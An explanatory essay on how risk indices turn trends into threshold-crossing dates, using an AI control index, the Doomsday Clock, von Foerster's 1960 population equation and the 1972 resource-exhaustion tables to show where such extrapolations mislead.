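# How risk indices turn trends into threshold-crossing dates, and where they mislead

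## How a few scores become a crossing date

A risk index is a single number that combines several scores or measurements of some danger, such as nuclear war, overpopulation, a warming climate or artificial intelligence (AI) escaping human control. Some builders of these indices also take a new reading every month or year and fit a growing curve to the readings. They then choose a value to represent the dangerous event, called the threshold, and publish the date on which the curve reaches it, called the crossing date. The practice has roots in the Doomsday Clock of 1947 and a population equation of 1960, and AI has recently provided new material for it. The arithmetic involves only a weighted average, a straight line and one logarithm.

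### From scores to an index

Statisticians have a standard method for the first half of the job, combining the scores into an index. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, sets out ten steps for people who rank countries. The builder defines what to measure, picks components, fills gaps in the data and checks how the components move together. The builder then scores the components on a common scale, weights and adds them, and tests how far the result depends on all these decisions. The last step is presentation. The ten steps don't include fitting a curve, setting a threshold or estimating a date. The makers of crossing dates add these from forecasting.

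An index has to convert its components to scores because they come in different units, and court cases can't be added to dollars. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* recommends the usual method to beginners: subtract the lowest value from each measurement, divide by the difference between the highest and lowest values, and multiply by 100, so that scores run from 0 to 100. In a ranking of countries, the worst and best performers set the two ends of the scale, but a global risk has no comparable group to draw them from, so the index's builder has to decide what 0 and 100 mean.

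A current example is the AI Overlord Index, which an AI governance business publishes monthly. *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (Bureau of AI, 2026) scores twelve public measures on a scale where 0 is the measure's level on the day ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and 100 is the point where AI would effectively be in charge of the thing measured. The measures are grouped into five parts. Each part has a weight, which is its share in the combined number, and contributes its score multiplied by that weight.

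| Part | Weight | Score, October 2026 | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does on its own | 32% | 65.3 | 20.9 |
| What AI can do | 22% | 51.0 | 11.2 |
| How much we lean on it | 20% | 24.8 | 5.0 |
| What AI broke | 14% | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Money and compute | 12% | 54.3 | 6.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 45.9 |

The makers then take off 5.4 points for AI rules in force, which leaves 40.5.

The builder of an index has to choose the weights, since the data don't determine them. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and says that equal weighting is a judgement too. The builder also chooses how to combine the scores. Two equally weighted scores of 80 and 20 average 50, but multiplying them and taking the square root gives 40, because a high score compensates less for a low one when the scores are multiplied.

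To get a series, the builder repeats all this at regular intervals and must keep the scale fixed. If a new measurement falls outside the old range, the lowest or highest value changes, and the builder must recalculate the earlier readings before comparing them with the new one. Adding a component also makes earlier and later readings harder to compare. The AI Overlord Index adds each measure when its data begin. In January 2025 it added figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to AI models, and the index rose from 11.5 to 15.0 that month. Some of that rise may come from the added figures rather than from events in January.

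### From an index to a date

The simplest way to get a date is to assume that the index rises by a constant number of points per year, as Bureau of AI does. Its index rose 11.5 points in the twelve months to October 2026 and was 59.5 points short of the threshold. At that rate, the remaining rise would take about 5.2 years (59.5 ÷ 11.5), which gives December 2031. The makers label this date the projected end of human control.

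Many other builders assume exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. A quantity that grows this way takes the same time to double from 10 to 20 as from 50 to 100, and that interval is its doubling time. Its curve gets steeper on an ordinary chart but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. An exponential curve through the AI Overlord Index's readings for October 2025 and October 2026 would reach 100 in mid-2029, more than two years before the published date.

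Forecasters like the logarithmic version because straight lines are easy to fit. Duke University's *The logarithm transformation* explains that the slope of a line through the natural logarithms of a series approximates its average percentage growth. A slope of 0.05 means growth of about 5% a year. The approximation is close up to about 20% and less accurate above that, so a slope of 0.23 means growth of 26% a year, not 23%.

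The crossing time takes three lines to derive. Let $I$ be the value of the fitted curve at the last reading, $b$ the growth rate in log terms and $T$ the threshold. After $t$ more years the curve stands at

$$I e^{bt}.$$

Setting this equal to $T$, dividing by $I$ and taking logarithms gives $bt = \ln(T/I)$, and so

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(T/I)}{b}.$$

The numerator is the distance left to the threshold on the logarithmic scale, and the denominator, $b$, is the growth rate. When $T = 2I$, the formula gives the doubling time, $\ln 2 / b$, or about $0.69 / b$.

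Percentage growth only makes sense for a quantity with a true zero. Twenty people are twice as many as ten, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, a review of what makes extrapolations succeed or fail, therefore recommends fitting an exponential trend only when the data have a true zero and small measurement errors. An index of danger whose builder chose the zero usually doesn't meet the first condition.

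### Five readings and a threshold of 100

Suppose a risk index stands at 20, 25, 32, 40 and 50 in years 0 to 4, and its makers have set the threshold at 100. Armstrong considers extrapolation from fewer than five readings risky, so five is about the minimum.

The usual way to draw the line is least squares, which picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between line and data as small as possible. Here the data are the logarithms of the readings. For five equally spaced years the slope is

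$$b = \frac{-2\ln 20 - \ln 25 + 0\cdot\ln 32 + \ln 40 + 2\ln 50}{10} = 0.230.$$

The middle reading has no effect on the growth rate, while the first and last count double. This is one reason the choice of endpoints matters so much.

| Year | Reading | Natural log of reading | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3.00 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 25 | 3.22 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 32 | 3.47 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 40 | 3.69 | 39.9 |
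| 4 | 50 | 3.91 | 50.2 |
| 5 | – | – | 63.2 |
| 6 | – | – | 79.6 |
| 7 | – | – | 100.2 |

The curve fits very well and passes 100 at year 7.0. The formula gives the same date, with $\ln(100/50.2)/0.230$ putting the crossing 3.0 years after the last reading. This matches the doubling time of 3.0 years because the index has to about double to reach 100.

If a critic puts the start of the danger at 200 instead of 100, the crossing date moves from year 7 to year 10, because doubling the threshold adds exactly one doubling time, $\ln 2/b$. A threshold of 1,000 moves it only to year 17. People can therefore disagree widely about where the danger begins and still get dates within a decade of each other, provided they all accept the growth rate and believe it will last that long.

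An error in the growth rate shifts the crossing date more when the threshold is further away, because it applies to the whole distance left. If the true rate is 10% lower than the fitted one, the wait becomes 11% longer. This adds four months to a three-year wait for a threshold of 100, and almost a year and a half to a thirteen-year wait for a threshold of 1,000. An error in the current level shifts the date by the same amount wherever the threshold is. If the index is really 10% lower today but grows at the same rate, the crossing comes five and a half months later.

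An error in one measurement affects both the estimated level and the estimated rate. If the last reading had been 48 instead of 50, the fit would cross at year 7.2, and with 52 it would cross at year 6.8. Armstrong cites a more extreme example from Alonso (1968). The estimate of the current population was accurate to within 1% and the process of change was known perfectly, but the forecast of change two periods ahead still had a margin of error of plus or minus 37%.

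The arbitrary zero also affects the crossing date. Adding ten points to the threshold and to every reading of the invented index leaves all the gaps between them unchanged, but the exponential then crosses at year 7.5. Subtracting ten points instead moves the crossing to year 6.2, so relabelling the axis alone can shift the date by more than a year.

Once the components have their scores, the date depends on the choice of weights, endpoints, curve and threshold. A threshold of 100 is an odd choice on a scale from 0 to 100, because if component scores stop at 100, their weighted average can reach 100 only when every component does. The threshold is also the easiest choice to leave unexamined, because 100 looks like the natural end of the scale. If scores do stop there, the December 2031 date for the AI Overlord Index requires two changes that a line through the total doesn't show. "What AI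 broke", which stood at 16.5 in October 2026 and had just fallen, must reach 100 within about five years, and the deduction for AI rules must fall to zero.

### What kind of statement the date is

A trend line is a curve that summarises past data, and anyone can extend it without claiming that future data will follow it. A projection is a claim about what will happen if stated assumptions hold. A prediction, or forecast, is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is to happen, and events can show it to be wrong.

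We can make all three kinds of statement about the invented index with the same number. "The fitted curve passes 100 in year 7" describes a trend line. "If the index keeps growing at this rate, it will pass 100 in year 7" is a projection, and it is true by arithmetic whatever happens later. Without the if-clause, it becomes a prediction, which needs some reason to think the growth will continue, and five readings don't provide one.

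Fields that regularly publish long-range numbers take some care to distinguish projections from forecasts. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, says that its national population projections are not forecasts and that they grow more uncertain the further out they run. In climate science, NCCS's *Projection*, a glossary entry from Switzerland's climate service, repeats the definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which says that projections depend on assumptions that may or may not come true. But people can easily turn a projection into a forecast by accident. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast or prediction as soon as someone calls it "most likely".

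Mark Twain joked about the same mistake in a passage that Armstrong quotes as a warning about long-range trends. The Lower Mississippi had become 242 miles shorter in 176 years. Extending that average rate is an acceptable way to draw a trend line, but it led Twain to a river only a mile and three-quarters long in another 742 years, with Cairo, Illinois, and New Orleans sharing a mayor.

The OECD handbook describes a similar measure called time distance. Women's life expectancy reached 75 years in Sweden in about 1960 and in the UK in 1970, so the UK was ten years behind on this measure. Like a crossing date, time distance turns a gap in level into a gap in years, but here both countries had actually reached the level, whereas a crossing date relies on a point extrapolated from the trend.

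The makers decide separately how to display the result. At year 4 they can report the invented index as a score (50 out of 100), a distance (50 points short, or one doubling away), a countdown (three years left) or a position on a clock face. The choice of display adds no information, because anyone with the five readings, the curve and the threshold can work out every version. A countdown that changes between yearly readings only subtracts the time that has passed since the last one.

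Converting a score into a date can change how the news sounds. In October 2026 the AI Overlord Index rose by 0.8 points, which indicates more danger. But the projected crossing date, which Bureau of AI put in its headline, moved about a month later, from November to December 2031, because the twelve-month rise had slowed from 11.9 points to 11.5.

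## A clock set by judgement and a date set by an equation, 1947 to 1960

The most famous countdown, the Doomsday Clock, is set by judgement rather than by an index with component scores, weights or fitted curves. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in Chicago in 1945 by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project, has published the clock since 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself. Midnight stands for the catastrophe. In 1960, three researchers in an electrical engineering department instead calculated a specific day for doomsday from an equation fitted to population figures.

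### Seven minutes to midnight

Martyl Langsdorf, a painter whose husband had worked on the atomic bomb, drew the clock for the first magazine cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", she said in a remark quoted in the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Every later setting has therefore been an adjustment from a starting point chosen for its look, not as a judgement about danger.

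Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor, decided when to move the hands until he died in 1973, and a board of experts then took over. According to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the board now has 18 members, with backgrounds from diplomacy to nuclear science. They meet twice a year, consult colleagues and announce a setting each January. Their chair, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, told Shapira (2026) that the board studies particular threats in depth, asks whether things got better or worse over the past year, and talks until it reaches a consensus, with "no math involved".

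| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Layout of the cover |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, deep cuts in arsenals |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Disorder among nuclear powers, inaction on climate |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, worsened by information warfare |
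| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry, expiring arms treaty, climate, AI |

Nobody has defined what a minute on the Clock represents, though the minutes look like a unit. Sandberg (2015), in *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight*, concluded that the Clock measures how urgent things feel to the people who run it, rather than time, probability or distance.

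Projecting a trend from the clock's settings produces meaningless dates, and the Bulletin publishes none. The hands moved from 100 seconds to midnight in January 2020 to 85 in January 2026, which is 2.5 seconds a year, and at that rate they would reach midnight in 2060. At the last year's rate of four seconds, they would reach it in 2047. An exponential through the same readings would never reach midnight, because taking a constant percentage off a number never brings it to zero. The meaning of a move's size has also changed. The board moved the hands by 30 seconds in 2018 but by one second in 2025, when it explained that this close to the precipice, even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger.

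No one can convert a clock setting into a probability either. When Shapira asked Holz for one, Holz said that answering "eighty-five seconds" wouldn't help, and gave a personal estimate of 30% or 40%, perhaps up to 50%, that civilisation ends from any cause within roughly a century. Spread evenly over a hundred years, that is about 0.4% to 0.7% a year. Sandberg had estimated the risk of nuclear war alone at 1.4% a year, with a range from 0.036% to 5.1%, by starting from almost no assumption about the risk and counting the years since 1945 without such a war. He warned that the figure looks exact but depends on suspect assumptions, and that such estimates can mislead when human behaviour drives the risk. Still, readers can dispute both estimates, because each gives the chance of a defined event over a defined period.

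### The case against the Clock, and the reply

Critics often start with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout. The Spectator's *What's moved the Doomsday Clock the most* (2023) points out that the next move, a few months later, was back to 12 minutes. Yet President Kennedy afterwards put the odds of all-out war during the crisis at between one in three and even. Chivers (2020), in *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off*, concedes that the Bulletin couldn't have reacted to a crisis that began and ended within days. But he finds it ridiculous that the hands stood closer to midnight in 2020 than in 1953, when both superpowers had just tested hydrogen bombs. He calls the Clock PR rather than scientific risk assessment.

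Other critics object more to the Clock's lack of a method. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, asks where the formal methodology is and whether anyone has reviewed it. He compares a clock that has never stood further than 17 minutes from midnight to a scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. That is about right on a 24-hour dial, where 17 minutes to midnight is 98.8% of the way through the day. Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, doubts the expertise of some people whose names lend the Clock authority. He argues that a Nobel laureate in biology probably has less to say about nuclear deterrence than someone who has spent a lifetime on security.

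The Clock originally tracked nuclear war, which could be over in an hour. The Bulletin added climate change in 2007, and later statements also cover biological threats, disinformation and AI. Its former head, Rachel Bronson, has admitted that it's much harder to say what "before midnight" and "after midnight" mean for climate. Faster, Please!'s *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine* (2026) objects to combining all these hazards in one countdown and argues that the hands have followed elite anxiety at least as much as danger. Holz has a reasonable answer to the first objection, which is that the hazards interact. He says a warming climate could drive refugees across borders and start a war that turns nuclear, and it would be pointless to argue about which hazard was to blame. That is a reason to study the hazards together, but it doesn't help the board decide how many seconds to move the hands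 after a bad year for the climate.

The Bulletin doesn't really dispute that the settings are subjective. Bronson told Esquire Singapore, in *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, that each one is a judgement by experts who work on these dangers every day. Her successor, Alexandra Bell, calls the Clock a metaphor and a call to action in the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Sandberg reports that when a journalist asked in 2015 why anyone should believe the warning after 68 years without an apocalypse, the panel replied that it was "not in the business of forecasting". The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* (2024), an outside defence, agrees with critics that the Clock lacks a method but says they miss the point, because the Clock is a symbol. Vuori's *A Timely Prophet* (2010) had already studied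 the resets as political acts in which scientists try to make a danger a security matter for all of humanity, or to stop treating it as one.

This defence works for the picture, but less well for what the Bulletin's own people say about it. The 2015 announcement called the probability of global catastrophe "very high", which is a vague forecast. Holz told Shapira that 2026 is the most dangerous moment in the Clock's history. Comparing 2026 with 1962 or 1983 in that way requires a fixed scale, but the list of dangers and the people who set the hands have both changed since then. The January announcement is good evidence only that a group of well-informed people is more worried than it was a year earlier. The picture has nevertheless attracted imitators. Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* notes that one of them, the business school IMD's AI Safety Clock,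 has no connection with the Bulletin.

Holz told Shapira that he has been working on a "doomsday equation", a name that was already taken, to put some formal reasoning behind the clock's settings. He said the interactions between threats matter most in the equation, because mild links between them change the result radically.

### A population that reaches infinity

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), an article in *Science*, begins with the standard models of population growth. In the simplest one, each individual adds the same number of new individuals per year, after deaths, so the population grows exponentially. The usual correction makes that number shrink as the population grows and food and space run short. This gives an S-shaped logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling. It fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

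Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from fruit flies because they can communicate. They form coalitions, until humanity is in effect one player in a game against nature. More people could then mean better technology and easier survival, so the three let the growth rate rise with the population. To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after throwing out those that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit gave

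$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the date in years. On average the estimates lay about 7% from the curve.

The bracket is the number of years left until the end date, and the number on top, 179 billion, is the population when one year is left. The exponent determines how much the population grows as the years left shrink. At 0.99, halving the years left multiplies the population by 1.99, so it nearly doubles. As $t$ approaches 2026.87, the bracket approaches zero and $N$ goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Here the rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, so it was 1.5% a year in 1960 and would be 9.9% with ten years to go.

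The curve reaches infinity at a finite date because each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. From 1960, the first doubling takes 34 years, the second 17 and the third 8. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the 67 years from 1960 to late 2026, just as the endless sum $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots$ adds up to 1. With three weeks left, the curve has doubled ten times and stands near three trillion people. An exponential curve takes the same time for every doubling, so it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

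The same contrast appears in the calculus. With the exponent rounded to 1, the assumption is that each person's contribution is proportional to the population, so that $dN/dt = cN^2$, whereas exponential growth has $dN/dt = aN$. The time needed to get from $N$ to infinity is then

$$\int_N^\infty \frac{dx}{cx^2} = \frac{1}{cN} \quad\text{for the hyperbola, and}\quad \int_N^\infty \frac{dx}{ax} = \infty \quad\text{for the exponential.}$$

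A hyperbola fitted to a growing trend passes every threshold, however high, before a fixed end date. The 1960 curve passes 100 billion people in early 2025 and a trillion in September 2026, so setting the danger level ten times higher delays the date by only about twenty months. On an exponential growing at the curve's 1960 rate, the same change would delay it by about 155 years. Choosing a hyperbola therefore largely determines the date, and this applies to every later countdown that uses one, including those fitted to AI data.

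### One day out of four thousand

The article's full title was "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The fit gave an end date of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years, so the title names one day in a range of about 4,000 days, from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The .87 does correspond to mid-November, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports a suspicion that the Friday the 13th was a joke.

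The 5.5 years cover only the scatter of the estimates around a hyperbola, not the possibility that a hyperbola is the wrong curve. *End of the world in 2026*, a web page with an adjustable plot of the equation, lets readers try other values. With an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100, the curve still fits reasonably well by eye.

The subtitle was more careful than the title, stating that the population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". That condition makes the statement a projection, but parts of the text omit it. The three wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and that readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve because "they will be squeezed to death". In 1962 they published a reply to critics titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" (listed in Umpleby, *Papers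 on World Population*), so the dispute over what kind of statement they had made began within about two years.

Opinions also differed on how seriously they meant it. Many commentators took the article as a tongue-in-cheek remark on population fears, while Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) introduced von Foerster as a man crying extinction with "earnest and scholarly equations". The article certainly contains jokes. In one, the three ran the curve backwards and found that the first human being, the point where $N$ equals 1, lived 200 billion years ago, several times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. The result is also a fair warning, since a curve that stays within about 7% of the estimates for two thousand years gives nonsense when someone extends it far enough in either direction.

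Other people repeated the date without the mathematics. In The Press' *Doomsday* (1966), a wire report, a scientist named Robert White-Stevens gave the same 13 November 2026 as the day when there would be "standing room only", with 50 billion people on Earth if present trends continued. Growing from the 3.375 billion of the time to 50 billion by 2026 would have taken about 4.5% growth a year for sixty years, roughly twice the highest global rate on record. White-Stevens also gave a density of 10,000 people per square mile of land, which is about ten times too high for 50 billion people.

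### How the curve did

Demographers disliked the article from the start. As The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts, they pointed out that the human population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. Harold Dorn wrote in Science in 1962 that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time.

The nine-month objection correctly rules out an infinite population, but it gives little indication of when the curve would fail, because the curve's doubling time only drops below nine months in spring 2025, at about 120 billion people. Dorn was wrong about the speed. The table compares the curve with population figures of the time. The 1994 figure comes from Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994), the 1997 figure from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion* (1997), and the 2024 figure from the United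 Nations.

| Year | Growth rate on the curve | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Curve ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1966 | 1.6% | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.92 |
| 1994 | 3.1% | 5.7 | 5.6 | 1.02 |
| 1997 | 3.4% | 6.3 | 5.8 | 1.09 |
| 2024 | 42% | 76 | 8.2 | 9.3 |

For three decades the real population was ahead of the doomsday schedule or close to it. Professional projections made in the 1960s and 1970s were repeatedly too low, and less accurate than the hyperbola. Umpleby's list of the published exchange includes a 1975 article in Science on whether doomsday was on target and one from 1987 that described the world population as "still ahead of schedule". Sources differ slightly on when this ended. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in The Week, says the population began to fall behind around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday,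 Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, has it still ahead in 1994. The population and the curve then differed by about 2%, well within the curve's usual error, so both sources may be right.

The assumption behind the curve had failed long before that. The hyperbola required the world's population growth rate to keep rising, but according to IBTimes UK the rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, only three years after the article appeared, and then began to fall. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies population, told Popular Science for *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". In 1963 the curve required growth of only about 1.6%, so the real population built up a lead over it that took decades to disappear. By 1994 the curve required 3.1% a year, while Moffett's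 remark that the population would double by 2035 at the current rate implies actual growth of about 1.7%. The population totals still matched the curve well for thirty years after the growth rate turned, although the falling rate could have revealed the trouble by the 1970s.

The 1960 article's two thousand years of data gave less support to its doomsday date than it might seem. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne, with their equation and the population evidence of his day, could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they chose that equation after seeing eleven centuries of data that Charlemagne didn't have. A real back-test would choose and fit the equation using only early data, then check it against later data. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the history with data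 from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found very slow exponential growth that gradually sped up and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extending the hyperbola gives a singularity in 2030, close to the original date. The hyperbola was therefore a real pattern, but it covered only two or three centuries, and most of the 1960 article's two millennia came before it.

### Whether the warning defeated itself

A forecast can turn out wrong because people heeded its warning. Sandberg mentions this possibility for the Doomsday Clock, and it fits the 1960 article unusually well. Von Foerster and colleagues asked for a control mechanism, which they nicknamed a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

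The article probably deserves little credit for slowing population growth, which peaked in 1963, too early for an article of late 1960 to have changed how many children the world was having. IBTimes UK attributes the long decline in fertility to contraception, women's education and employment, and the move to cities, all of which would have mattered without the equation. People did use the article in politics, though not always for its intended purpose. In 1963 a chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee to argue for pesticides as a way to help feed the extra billions. In a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, it served as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to want a larger population. The article may have added a little to the general alarm about population, and that alarm may have helped to spread birth control, but this accounts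 for only a small part of the decline in fertility. Although the birth rate halved, the population kept growing because death rates fell too, and the UN expects it to keep rising to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

The Clock is even harder to assess. If nuclear war doesn't come, its defenders can say that the warning worked and its critics can say that the danger was exaggerated, and the settings contain nothing that would show who is right.

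Friday 13 November 2026, the date predicted for an infinite population, passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported the failure but wrongly described the model as exponential. Exponential growth at a constant 1.5% a year, the rate the curve gave for 1960, would have taken the population from 3.0 billion in that year to about 8.1 billion in November 2026. The match is partly luck, since real growth was faster at first and slower later. But almost all of the model's error came from assuming that the growth rate would keep rising.

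The economist Javier Birchenall reached a similar verdict in Science in October 2026, in an essay summarised in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). He thinks the mathematics is sound and the error was to treat the conditions of one period as permanent. He notes that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall then jokingly offered his own doomsday, Tuesday 5 May 3108, when the last human would be gone if the whole world lost people at Japan's rate of 0.77% a year. At that rate, however, about two million people would still be alive on that day, so his date also depends on either a threshold or a decline that speeds up.

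## Years until a resource runs out: the exponential index of 1972

The population equation of 1960 reached infinity on its end date, so its makers didn't need to choose a threshold. Calculating when copper will run out requires a threshold, which is the amount of copper that miners can still extract. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth* printed a table of the years of supply left for nineteen minerals and fuels. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed by Dennis Meadows, wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an international group of industrialists, scientists and officials. Most of the book is about a computer model of the world, but both supporters and critics focused on the table because it had numbers for things people could buy.

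### Three columns of years

The first column gives the static index, which is known reserves divided by the current year's use. Reserves are the part of a mineral that miners have located and could extract at a profit today. The gold reserves known in 1970 would have lasted 11 years at that year's rate of use.

But use was growing, so the team added an exponential index. Let $R$ be the reserves, $C$ the current yearly use, $s = R/C$ the static index and $r$ the growth rate of use. After $x$ years, yearly use is $Ce^{rx}$, and the total used over $t$ years is

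$$\int_0^t Ce^{rx}\,dx = \frac{C}{r}\left(e^{rt}-1\right).$$

The reserves run out when this total equals $R$. Dividing both sides by $C$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(rs+1)}{r}.$$

The rising curve here is cumulative use, the threshold is the stock of reserves, and $t$ is the time until the crossing date. For gold, with $s = 11$ and $r = 0.041$, the formula gives $\ln(1.451)/0.041$, or about 9 years. The third column repeats the calculation with five times the reserves, to allow for new discoveries. For gold, this raises $s$ to 55 but $t$ to only $\ln(3.255)/0.041$, or about 29 years.

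| Resource | Growth of use per year | Static index (years) | Exponential index (years) | Exponential index, five times the reserves (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Mercury | 2.6% | 13 | 13 | 41 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Coal | 4.1% | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |

The two 13s for mercury can't both be right, since growing use always shortens the wait. The formula gives 11 years.

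### Why a larger stock buys so little time

Coal shows the effect best. At constant use, the known reserves would last 2,300 years, but growth of 4.1% a year cuts this to 111, and reserves five times as large would add only 39 years. When the stock is large, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and the index behaves like any other exponential crossing date. Doubling the stock then adds about one doubling time of use, which is 17 years at 4.1%.

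The book made the same argument about farmland, where each doubling of yields would put off a shortage by only about 30 years. It concluded that "precise numerical assumptions about the limits of the earth are unimportant" compared with exponential growth. Even if all chromium were recycled without loss, yearly demand would exceed the whole stock after 235 years.

This works less well for the metals with the earliest run-out dates. Gold's reserves were so small compared with its use that growth in consumption had little time to build up, and a fivefold increase in reserves more than triples the time until they run out, from 9 years to 29. Estimating gold's run-out date therefore required a fairly accurate figure for the stock.

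The argument also holds only if the growth rate lasts. If use stops growing, five times the gold lasts the full 55 years. If use shrinks by a constant fraction $d$ each year, all future use adds up to only $1/d$ years of current use, so a stock larger than that never runs out. If use falls by 2% a year, the threshold is 50 years of current use.

Additions to reserves can also make the index misleading. If mining companies find enough ore to replace what they dig up and to make reserves grow as fast as use, $s$ stays the same. The formula then gives the same number of years each year, so the crossing date moves one year later each time.

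### What happened to gold, copper and mercury

Counting from 1970, the table's dates for gold running out were 1979, or 1999 with five times the reserves. The 1970 reserves were about 11,000 tons. Miners produced about 3,300 tons in 2025, a rate that would use up the 1970 reserves in forty months. *Gold* (Sheaffer, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey, puts the remaining reserves at 66,000 tons.

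| | Gold, 1970 | Gold, 2025 | Copper, 1970 | Copper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves (tons) | 11,000 | 66,000 | 280 million | 980 million |
| Yearly use or mine output (tons) | 1,000 | 3,300 | 7.8 million | 23 million |
| Static index (years) | 11 | 20 | 36 | 43 |

The yearly figures for 1970 are calculated from the book's reserves and static indices, while those for 2025 are output from mines. The World Gold Council, an industry body, gives a higher figure for gold mined in 2025, 3,672 tonnes, in *World's top 20 largest gold mines (2026 Updated)* (2026). That would make the static index 18 years.

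Jewellery, bars, coins and central banks take 92% of gold by Sheaffer's breakdown, and the owners can melt it down and sell it again, so most gold isn't used up. Manufacturers do use some up, in electronics for example, but they have learned to use less or to replace it with palladium, platinum or silver. The price has also changed what counts as a reserve. The US Treasury still values its gold at the official 1973 price of $42.22 an ounce, but the market price in 2025 was about $3,300. At that price, much poorer ore is worth mining. Investors and central banks drove much of the recent rise, so the higher price is weak evidence that ore is getting scarce.

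The table implied that copper would run out in 1991, or in 2018 if reserves were five times as large. The US Geological Survey now uses copper to explain why "reserves data are dynamic". Miners have extracted about 712 million tons since 1970, two and a half times that year's reserves, yet reserves are now 3.5 times what they were then. The survey describes reserves as a working inventory. Drilling costs money, so companies prove only as much ore as their business needs, and they look for more when they expect to sell more. Known reserves, the index's threshold, therefore tend to rise along with consumption.

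Hindsight also shows that the error in the size of the stock, which was supposed to be unimportant, affected the copper date more than the error in the growth rate. Copper output has grown by about 2% a year since 1970, not 4.6%. Using 2% in the formula with the 1970 reserves lengthens the time until copper runs out from 21 years to 27. Keeping 4.6% but replacing the 1970 reserves with the copper mined since then plus today's reserves, a total six times as large, lengthens it to 52. Making both corrections gives 84 years, or about 2054.

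The year 2054 is not a reliable new run-out date, because estimates of total copper resources have also risen. In 1970 geologists put the world's copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 1.6 billion tons. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) cites an assessment for 2015 that put identified deposits at 1.5 billion tons and undiscovered deposits at another 3.5 billion. It also reports that aluminium has replaced copper in power cables and car radiators, plastic in water pipes, and optical fibre in telecommunications. The US copper price did reach a record in 2025, but analysts mainly blamed uncertainty over tariffs.

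Mercury use fell instead of continuing to grow. The book's figures imply use of about 9,000 tons a year around 1970. According to Sheaffer's *Mercury* (2026), mines outside the United States produced about 210 tons in 2025. Governments restricted mercury because it is poisonous, and manufacturers switched to digital thermometers, other types of battery and LED lamps. Sheaffer judges that the known resources are enough for centuries.

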